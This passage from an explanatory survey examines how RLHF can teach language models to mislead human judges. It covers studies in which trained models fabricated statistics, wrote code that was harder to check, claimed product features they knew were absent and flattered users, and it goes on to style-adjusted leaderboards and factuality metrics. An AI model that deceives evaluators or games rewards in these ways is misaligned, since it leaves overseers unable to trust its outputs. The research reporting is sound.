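where the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is taken over the old model's answers. In the example this gives 0.48/1.6, or 30 points, for polish and zero for correctness. A proxy that also gave credit for correctness would have raised the share of right answers. The effect of RLHF on wrong answers therefore depends on what the reward model can detect.

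Shapira and colleagues apply the result to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Training changes this tendency little in a model that almost never endorsed the belief beforehand. It can increase sycophancy even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the trained models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

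### The first experiment with human judges

Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting them to deceive or training them on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading models without anyone intending it. They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 to answer questions about a passage and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs.

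The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained two proxies for this task. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. Each unit test runs the code on one input and checks the output. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely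 as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and proxy | Change in approval | False positive rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
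|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness improved little, if at all, in the three set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result as an example, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general proxy. After training with the task-specific proxy, the readers were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

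Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each set-up, so the increase can't come from one version having failed on questions that are harder to judge. The share of wrong verdicts rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible judges. Judges also worked at least as hard on the answers given after training, spending 558 seconds on a program compared with 540 before.

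A control experiment suggests that the proxy was the cause. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. The arguments about passages were mostly unconvincing because the reward had not favoured good explanations, and many readers marked themselves as unsure.

### What the models learned to do

The passage model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but readers found the later inventions more convincing. The earlier ones were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reader accepted them: "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also picked misleading fragments from the passage and stopped contradicting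 itself. The earlier version sometimes defended one option at first and the other by the end, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

In programming, the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the model never saw those tests in training. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but judges found its fault quickly because its structure was clear.

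The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more nested loops, so judges had to rely on tests they could write in a few minutes. It also contained fewer of the obvious slips that judges look for, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these slips is an improvement, but it also makes judges more likely to miss a hidden error.

### The failed replication

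Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found faults in its code. During training, the passage model received only the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these openings lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

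These faults matter because they made reward almost unrelated to correctness, as in the table of plain and polished answers. The model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify one, so training could improve little except how convincing an argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general proxy and gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the new model and prompts but the story cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy in that run no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

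The replication covered one of the three set-ups and involved no human judges. It shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the relevant text. The higher accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining 28% of answers had become more convincing. The new reward prompt also marked which quotations appeared word for word in the story, which exposed one of the tricks that had fooled readers in 2024.

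Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either, and because many companies without the resources of the largest laboratories also cut long inputs. This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim than their paper made, namely that a model can learn to mislead people when its supervision is poor. The paper attributed the effect to "standard, innocuous practices" and didn't mention the cuts. Their human readers also had the story, so a reward model without it imitates them poorly.

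The criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Still, Chandna and colleagues write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

None of this changes the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever the reason. But the experiment doesn't show that well-run RLHF has the same effect, and the sizes of the increases shouldn't be applied to other models. Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on a newer model.

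### A model that had the facts

A shopping experiment avoids one fault of the passage experiment because the assistant could see the relevant facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models, acting as shopping assistants, a table of product features hidden from the customer. A customer might need an 8K television, ask the assistant which televisions have that resolution, and then decide what to buy. A larger Llama model played the customer and supplied the training feedback, so the approval came from a simulated person.

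Liang and colleagues trained some models on feedback given right after the conversation, and others on feedback given after the simulated customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out, a method they call *hindsight simulation*. They then tested one model of each kind on 200 real people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

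| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome (out of 5) | Rating after outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a tester who collected only those would have found nothing to choose between the two assistants.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same trained models, counted how often the assistant claimed that a product had the required feature. When the table stated that the product lacked the feature, the claim appeared in 11.8% of answers before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table gave no information, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the features suggested that it had mostly kept the information but stopped reporting it.

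Compared with the passage questions, this is better evidence that approval can teach a model to misstate facts it has. However, the models were small, the task was narrow, and the judge in training again had no way to check the claims. Both papers rest on the same training project, so they aren't independent confirmations.

### Llama 4 Maverick and selective submission

Human approval also decides public rankings such as Chatbot Arena's. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, but fell to fifth under *style control*, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. When the Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd.

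The fall from second to fifth compares the same model's votes with and without the adjustment, so it is evidence about presentation. It suggests that length and formatting helped, but that most of the high rank came from something else, which could be better content or features of style that the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a friendly tone. The fall from second to 32nd compares two different models. A customer who relied on the ranking would have received a model that voters liked much less, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to presentation. Neither figure shows which version was more often correct.

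Selective submission can raise a score even if no voter cares about style. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million Arena comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good and chance errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, which would let readers allow for this error.

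In practice, the versions probably differ in quality and style. If a company tests several tones and publishes the version that wins the most votes, it is selecting for what voters like, which is part of what a reward model does in training. The count of 27 doesn't show how the versions differed, so the two effects can't be separated in Meta's case.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. When they raised its share of the training mix from 0% to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have learned what Arena users ask, what they like to read, or both. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

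### Changes to training rewards

The same month, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its very large audience. The model told a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful", according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI attributes a regression of this kind to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' reactions has led deployed models to mislead people. Their doubts are about training on the judgments of hired annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery.

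For tasks with checkable results, developers have increasingly replaced human approval with tests of the results. DeepSeek, for example, trained its January 2025 model, R1, to reason by rewarding mathematical answers that matched a key and programs that passed tests. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this change. The replication does too, because a better-informed reward model was enough to make training improve accuracy.

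Many requests have no answer key, and the reward for them still includes some form of preference. Hindsight simulation is one proposal for these cases. Shapira and colleagues propose another, penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Both are research proposals, and the leading developers publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to tell whether they use either method or how heavily they still weight approval.

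A checkable reward can also be a weak proxy for correctness. The programs that fooled the judges in Wen and colleagues' study were rewarded for passing real tests, but only the two easiest for each problem.

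## Adjusting preference scores for style

Many open-ended questions have no answer key, so an evaluator may have only votes for one answer over another. These votes reflect both what the answers claim and how they look. A statistician can try to separate out the effect of style by estimating how much each stylistic feature sways voters, then calculating how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Chatbot Arena ranks language models this way.

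### From votes to strengths

The calculation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number for its ability. If A has ability a and B has ability b, then

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{1}{1+b/a}.$$

A competitor with three times its opponent's ability wins 75% of the time. Now write each ability as a power of e, so that a = e<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup> and b = e<sup>β<sub>B</sub></sup>. The ratio b/a becomes e<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)</sup>, which gives

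$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B).$$

The exponents β are the *strengths*, and only the gap between them matters. The usual reward model in RLHF has the same form, with reward scores in place of strengths.

Gaps in strength add up along a chain of opponents, so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the statistical model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met. The Arena can therefore rank many models even though each voter compares only two at a time. But adding gaps this way is an assumption, and it fails if C is good at exactly the things A does badly.

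The Arena estimates the strengths by logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

### Adding style to the regression

The Arena's adjustment dates from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), a post by the research group that ran the site at the time. It adds four features to each row: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The model becomes

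$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4).$$

Here γ<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly voters respond to feature k, and z<sub>k</sub> measures how much more of that feature A's answer has. If the two answers have f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> of a feature, then

$$z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right).$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A difference of 20 tokens gives a fraction of 20/1,020, or 0.02, when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, when they have 40 and 20. Normalising then expresses each feature in standard deviations, so that the coefficients are comparable.

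Suppose A and B are equally strong, their answers have the same formatting, A's answer is longer by one standardised unit, and the length coefficient is 0.5. A's chance of winning is then σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or 62%. To remove the effect of length, the analyst sets z to zero, which brings the chance back to 50%. The Arena leaves the votes unchanged and ranks the models by the strengths β from the regression with style terms.

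The coefficients that LMSYS estimated were smaller than 0.5:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, which is enough to reverse a ranking. If model A is stronger than model B by 0.2, A should win 55% of comparisons between answers in the same style. If B's answers are one unit longer, A wins only 49%, and a ranking without style terms would put B first.

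Length influenced Arena voters far more than formatting did, whereas most of Soumik's model judges responded more to markdown than to padding. But the Arena's length coefficient also includes any credit voters gave for the extra information in longer answers, and Soumik's padding added no information.

The regression can separate length from strength only because a model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But A may write more on the questions where it has more to contribute.

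### Which models moved in 2024

The adjustment moved several well-known models. Ranks can tie, which is why several models start in sixth place.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

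The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell a long way, and both Claude models rose. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change when the regression included all four features.

The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. The style-adjusted ranking fits that experience better. This only weakly supports the method, because the regression includes no data on which answers were right.

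A model's rank also depends on which style features the analyst adjusts for. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th with no adjustment, 14th when adjusted for length, 8th when adjusted for formatting and 10th when adjusted for both. Length had the largest coefficient, but adjusting for formatting changed this model's rank more.

### Tone and other later additions

Counting headers and lists does not capture tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Arena also adjusted for the number of emojis and for each model's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which had already lost places after the first adjustment, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

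Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases. Arena thinks this is likely because some users ask the model to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer answers that do. A harsh tone is part of the task for these users, so adjusting scores to remove the effect of tone also removes credit for doing what they asked.

Arena's *FAQ* still describes the ranking as a Bradley-Terry model with additional features for style. The company publishes the code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, along with some of the votes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and try other features. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in August 2025 the company made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

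In May 2026 Arena added two terms to its regression that are unrelated to writing style. It had begun to turn a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the conversation. The regression could correct for these biases only after someone had noticed them.

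### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar adjustment for a model judge before the Arena did. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. The paper found that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

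They then modelled the judge's preference for model m over the baseline b on instruction x as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

The θs are overall strengths, L is the length of an answer, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so when one answer is already much longer than the other, extra length hardly matters. Unlike the Arena, Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length coefficient φ for each model. The last term uses the difficulty d<sub>x</sub> of the instruction, since a model may do relatively better on some instructions than on others. To get the adjusted win rate, they delete the length term and average the remaining prediction over all 805 instructions. A model still scores 50% against itself, and a win rate of 70% still becomes 30% when the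 two models swap places.

After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The remaining eight-point drop for concise answers could be leftover bias, or the short answers may have omitted something useful. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell eight places, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them to the judge's preferences.

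The adjusted ranking also agreed more closely with the Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). But the Arena had no style control then, and LMSYS found a few months later that its voters also favored longer answers. The higher correlation therefore shows that the adjusted judge was closer to human voters, who may share some of its biases.

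The correction also gave developers a new way to cheat. They could cut every poor answer to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the adjusted rate only to 12.2%.

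### When length carries content

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from the model to the verdict, and estimate what the verdict would be if length had no influence on it. This adjustment is appropriate when the extra words are padding, but when an answer is longer because it covers more of the problem, the adjustment also removes credit for that coverage. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

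Two recent studies that checked answers against reference material show how hard it is to tell these cases apart by looking at a correlation. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered them, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times using the exam's scoring guidance, which included an official answer for 16 of the questions.

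Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The median correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge. Yet Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters versus 230), and the two models' average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875 out of 1). Luna's three configurations produced answers of nearly the same length, but their average scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934.

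Lin's explanation is that an answer that meets more of the marking criteria tends to be longer, while a wordy style adds characters without earning marks. An analyst who treated the correlation between length and marks within questions as a bias, and adjusted for it, would take away credit that complete answers had earned and deduct marks from Sonnet for a length bonus it never received.

The two findings are harder to reconcile than Lin suggests. Every writer answered every question, so if longer answers usually scored higher on the same question, Sonnet should have come out ahead. Sonnet may have lost a few questions by wide margins and won many of the rest narrowly. Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps, so they could be positive even though the averages were nearly equal. The correlations may also include the blank answer sheet that Lin added as a check on the judges. It had no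 length and no marks, so if all the other answers to a question tied, it alone would produce a correlation of about +0.6. The near-equal averages are the firmer result, though they come from only 24 questions and no human marker scored the answers.

The scoring guidance may also explain why wordiness didn't raise scores. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria but kept any official answers, and the judges' reliability (the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges) barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. When he removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. Arena voters get no such guidance, so they may reward wordiness where Lin's judges didn't.

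In the second study, the models that wrote longer answers really were better. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models write answers to 737 legal questions. Two model judges then scored each answer for factual agreement with one written by an expert. Average length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. The correlation between a model's average length and its correctness was +0.78. Across the 11,055 individual answers, the correlation between length and correctness was +0.21.

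The correctness score is mostly an F1 score, which rises with the number of claims that match the expert's answer and falls with the number that don't, so padding alone shouldn't raise it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that stronger models wrote more and scored higher because of the additional correct content. Adjusting the scores to equal length would remove part of the lead that came from this content.

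Controlling for length is the right choice for another comparison in the same data. Models that wrote denser prose, according to standard readability formulas for Spanish, also seemed to be more correct, but density was correlated with length. After Manrique and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation between ease of reading and correctness was −0.31, indistinguishable from zero with only 15 models (p = 0.27). The apparent advantage of dense prose could therefore be an effect of length, although a moderate link can't be ruled out with so few models. Controlling for length helps show whether density itself matters, but it is misleading for judging which model knows more law.

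### Features nobody counted

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. The effect of an unmeasured feature can show up in the coefficients of features that correlate with it. In LMSYS's regression with formatting alone, lists had a coefficient of 0.111, which fell to 0.031 when length was added. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so most of the first coefficient reflected the effect of length.

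A missing feature can distort the strengths in the same way. Suppose A and B are equally good, but B uses more jargon in every answer, which adds 0.3 to its side of the formula, so B wins 57% of the votes. With no term for jargon, the regression estimates that B is stronger by 0.3. Adding a term may not fix this. If each model used the same amount of jargon in all its answers, no number of votes could show whether B won because of its jargon or its ability. Separating the two requires answers from the same model with different amounts of jargon.

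Some persuasive qualities are even harder to count. The fabricated statistics that convinced readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would not have changed a count of headers or bold passages. How directly an answer addresses the question is also hard to count. In the Colombian study, judges gave every model a high average for this quality, between 0.73 and 0.82, while no model averaged above 0.451 for correctness. Across individual answers, the correlation between the two was only 0.08. A voter without legal training could easily prefer the more responsive answer, and none of the Arena's published style terms would correct for that.

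### Regression and rewriting

Evaluators can instead remove differences in style before anyone votes. A model rewrites both answers at the same level of formality, with the same formatting and without padding, and the judge compares the rewritten versions. Manrique and colleagues did a limited version of this by removing traces of each model's identity before a judge or a legal expert scored its answers. Full rewriting would also change the tone and vocabulary.

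Rewriting can deal with features that nobody has listed, such as jargon, because the rewriter replaces the whole text. It can also remove padding without removing content. If the rewriter is told to keep every claim, an answer with twice as many claims stays longer, and the judge can still give credit for the extra claims. But a regression that adjusts for length compares the answers as if they were equally long, whatever the extra words contain.

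The rewriter may change the content as well as the style. A good rewriter would turn the grand version of the student's answer about 16/64 into "strike out the two sixes to get 1/4", which makes the invalid step easy to see. But a model that can simplify fractions correctly might write "divide both numbers by 16" instead, and the judge would then give the student credit for the rewriter's reasoning. The rewriter might also drop a qualification or resolve a contradiction that should have lowered the answer's score. Someone therefore has to compare the claims and steps before and after rewriting, at least for a sample of answers.

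Regression carries no such risk, because voters judge the original answers. It also takes less work, because the Arena could adjust votes it had already collected, while rewriting requires new answers and new verdicts. But its estimates rely on naturally occurring differences in style, which come with differences in content. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it planned randomised trials of length and markdown. Like the experiments on model judges, such trials require rewriting answers without changing their claims.

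## Measuring factual accuracy

To measure factual accuracy, an evaluator has to compare the answer's claims with evidence. Regression and rewriting can't show whether an answer is true, and a fabricated statistic can remain after both. A long answer contains many claims, some true and some false. A short question needs only one comparison with an answer key, but the evaluator has to decide how to score a model that says it doesn't know.

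### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Current methods for long answers have up to five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims short enough to be true or false as a whole.
2. Discard whatever nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and metaphors.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Label each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence.
5. Calculate precision, the share of claims with support, and, if completeness matters, a measure of how much the answer covers.

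Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed an early and influential version, *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

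A system's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. All three systems were also less accurate near the end of a biography than at the start, so a test of short answers can overstate the accuracy of long ones.

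Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which a model reads relevant Wikipedia passages and labels each fact. The best variant for each system came within two points of the human score. But the scores can be close even when individual labels are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, labelling InstructGPT's facts by coin flip would give a score of 50%, 7.5 points from the human score, while one variant that read Wikipedia was off by 14 points.

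SAFE, the *Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator* (Wei et al., 2024), checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and tries to remove irrelevant ones. But like FActScore, it extracts every claim. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that it produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and split one remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". These extra claims change the score. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, adding three trivial true claims raises its precision from 90% to 92% (12/13).

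Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, along with the details needed to identify it. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim and leaves out a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. Three annotators compared lists of claims from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Researchers still use VeriScore; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5 as the checker.

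### Precision and the number of true claims

Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. VeriScore therefore combines it with a measure of recall that SAFE's creators introduced. If an answer makes C checkable claims and S of them have support, then

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs to count as complete. The combined score is the harmonic mean of its two parts, so it is low if either part is low, and it is 0 if no claim has support.

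Suppose that one model answers a history question plainly, with ten claims, and another gives a dense answer with thirty.

| | Plain answer | Dense answer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 | 24 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| F<sub>1</sub>@K with K = 8 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| F<sub>1</sub>@K with K = 20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The plain answer has higher precision, but the dense one makes more than twice as many true claims and six times as many false ones. The combined score favours the plain answer for K up to 10 and the dense one from 11 upwards. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the tested models made in that subject area. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. Either way, K depends on how much the other models write rather than how much the question requires.

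Another way to choose is to weigh the harm of a false claim against the value of a true one. If each false claim cancels out three true ones, the two answers tie at six points each. If false claims are more harmful than that, as they might be in medical advice, the plain answer is better. Publishing the counts of true and false claims lets readers apply their own weights.

The same conflict arises with real models. In Min and colleagues' automatic test, the open-weight models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca made roughly 7 true and 10 false claims, and Vicuna 18 true and 27 false. Song and colleagues' results show the effect of recall. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and an earlier one 56.0, a gap they attribute to the newer version's shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences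 against 16.

### When the checker is wrong

An "unsupported" claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results VeriScore retrieved. The annotators found that the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't cover part of the claim or the connection between its parts. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, so either a poor answer or a poor search can lower the precision it reports.

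Direct audits also find many false alarms among flagged errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares four versions of a checking system, each of which flagged between 141 and 157 claims. In the best version, only 50.6% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations. Working with finer pieces of text caught more real errors (72 against 63) but also produced more false alarms. If a checker flags 20 of an answer's 100 claims and misses no errors, but half of its flags are mistaken, the answer's precision is 90%, not the 80% calculated from the flags. An evaluator can estimate this correction by having a person recheck samples of both flagged and accepted claims, since the accepted ones may include errors that the checker missed.

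Some of the mistakes occur because the checker uses too little of the source. SAFE and VeriScore rely on the short snippets shown in search results, which may omit a table or footnote needed to judge the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a checker that opens web pages and PDFs and searches again when it needs more evidence. On just over 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the cited source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The difference between the two checkers amounts to seven or eight claims, all from ten answers, so it is at most weak evidence that the *HalluHard* checker is better.

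### Harder tests of long answers

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. On LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web access. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model has to cite sources except in programming conversations.

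Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without. The models tested are from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or if the cited source doesn't support the claim, so the rate can include true claims with wrong citations. The rate also averages two different units, whole answers for programming questions and single claims for the other subjects. A programming answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one invented package or function.

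Measuring bad references separately from sources that don't support the claim is more informative. On questions about research papers, web search reduced Opus's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search had bad references for 6.4% of claims and sources that failed to support 51.6%. Checking only that the cited papers existed would therefore have missed most of the problems.

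HalluHard checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes models with long and short answers comparable, and it does stop long answers from dominating the average. But it still estimates precision, not recall, so a model that wrote five safe sentences per answer would score well.

### Short questions and the option of not answering

For short questions, an evaluator can write the answer key in advance. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), a widely used example, has questions chosen so that their answers shouldn't change over time. A grading model labels each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models that can search now have little room to improve on this test. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, but the answer key is wrong for an estimated 3% of questions. If the model was right on all of those, key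 errors would account for about three-fifths of its apparent failures, so small differences between scores at this level mean little.

FACTS Parametric uses the same grading scheme. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, selected 2,104 questions that reflect what people look up, and kept only those that five models with public weights had all failed to answer. Three people checked each answer, and a Wikipedia page had to support it. Models must answer without searching. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and ignores the few replies that the grader couldn't classify.

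| Model | Right | Not attempted | Right, of those attempted | F<sub>1</sub> | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
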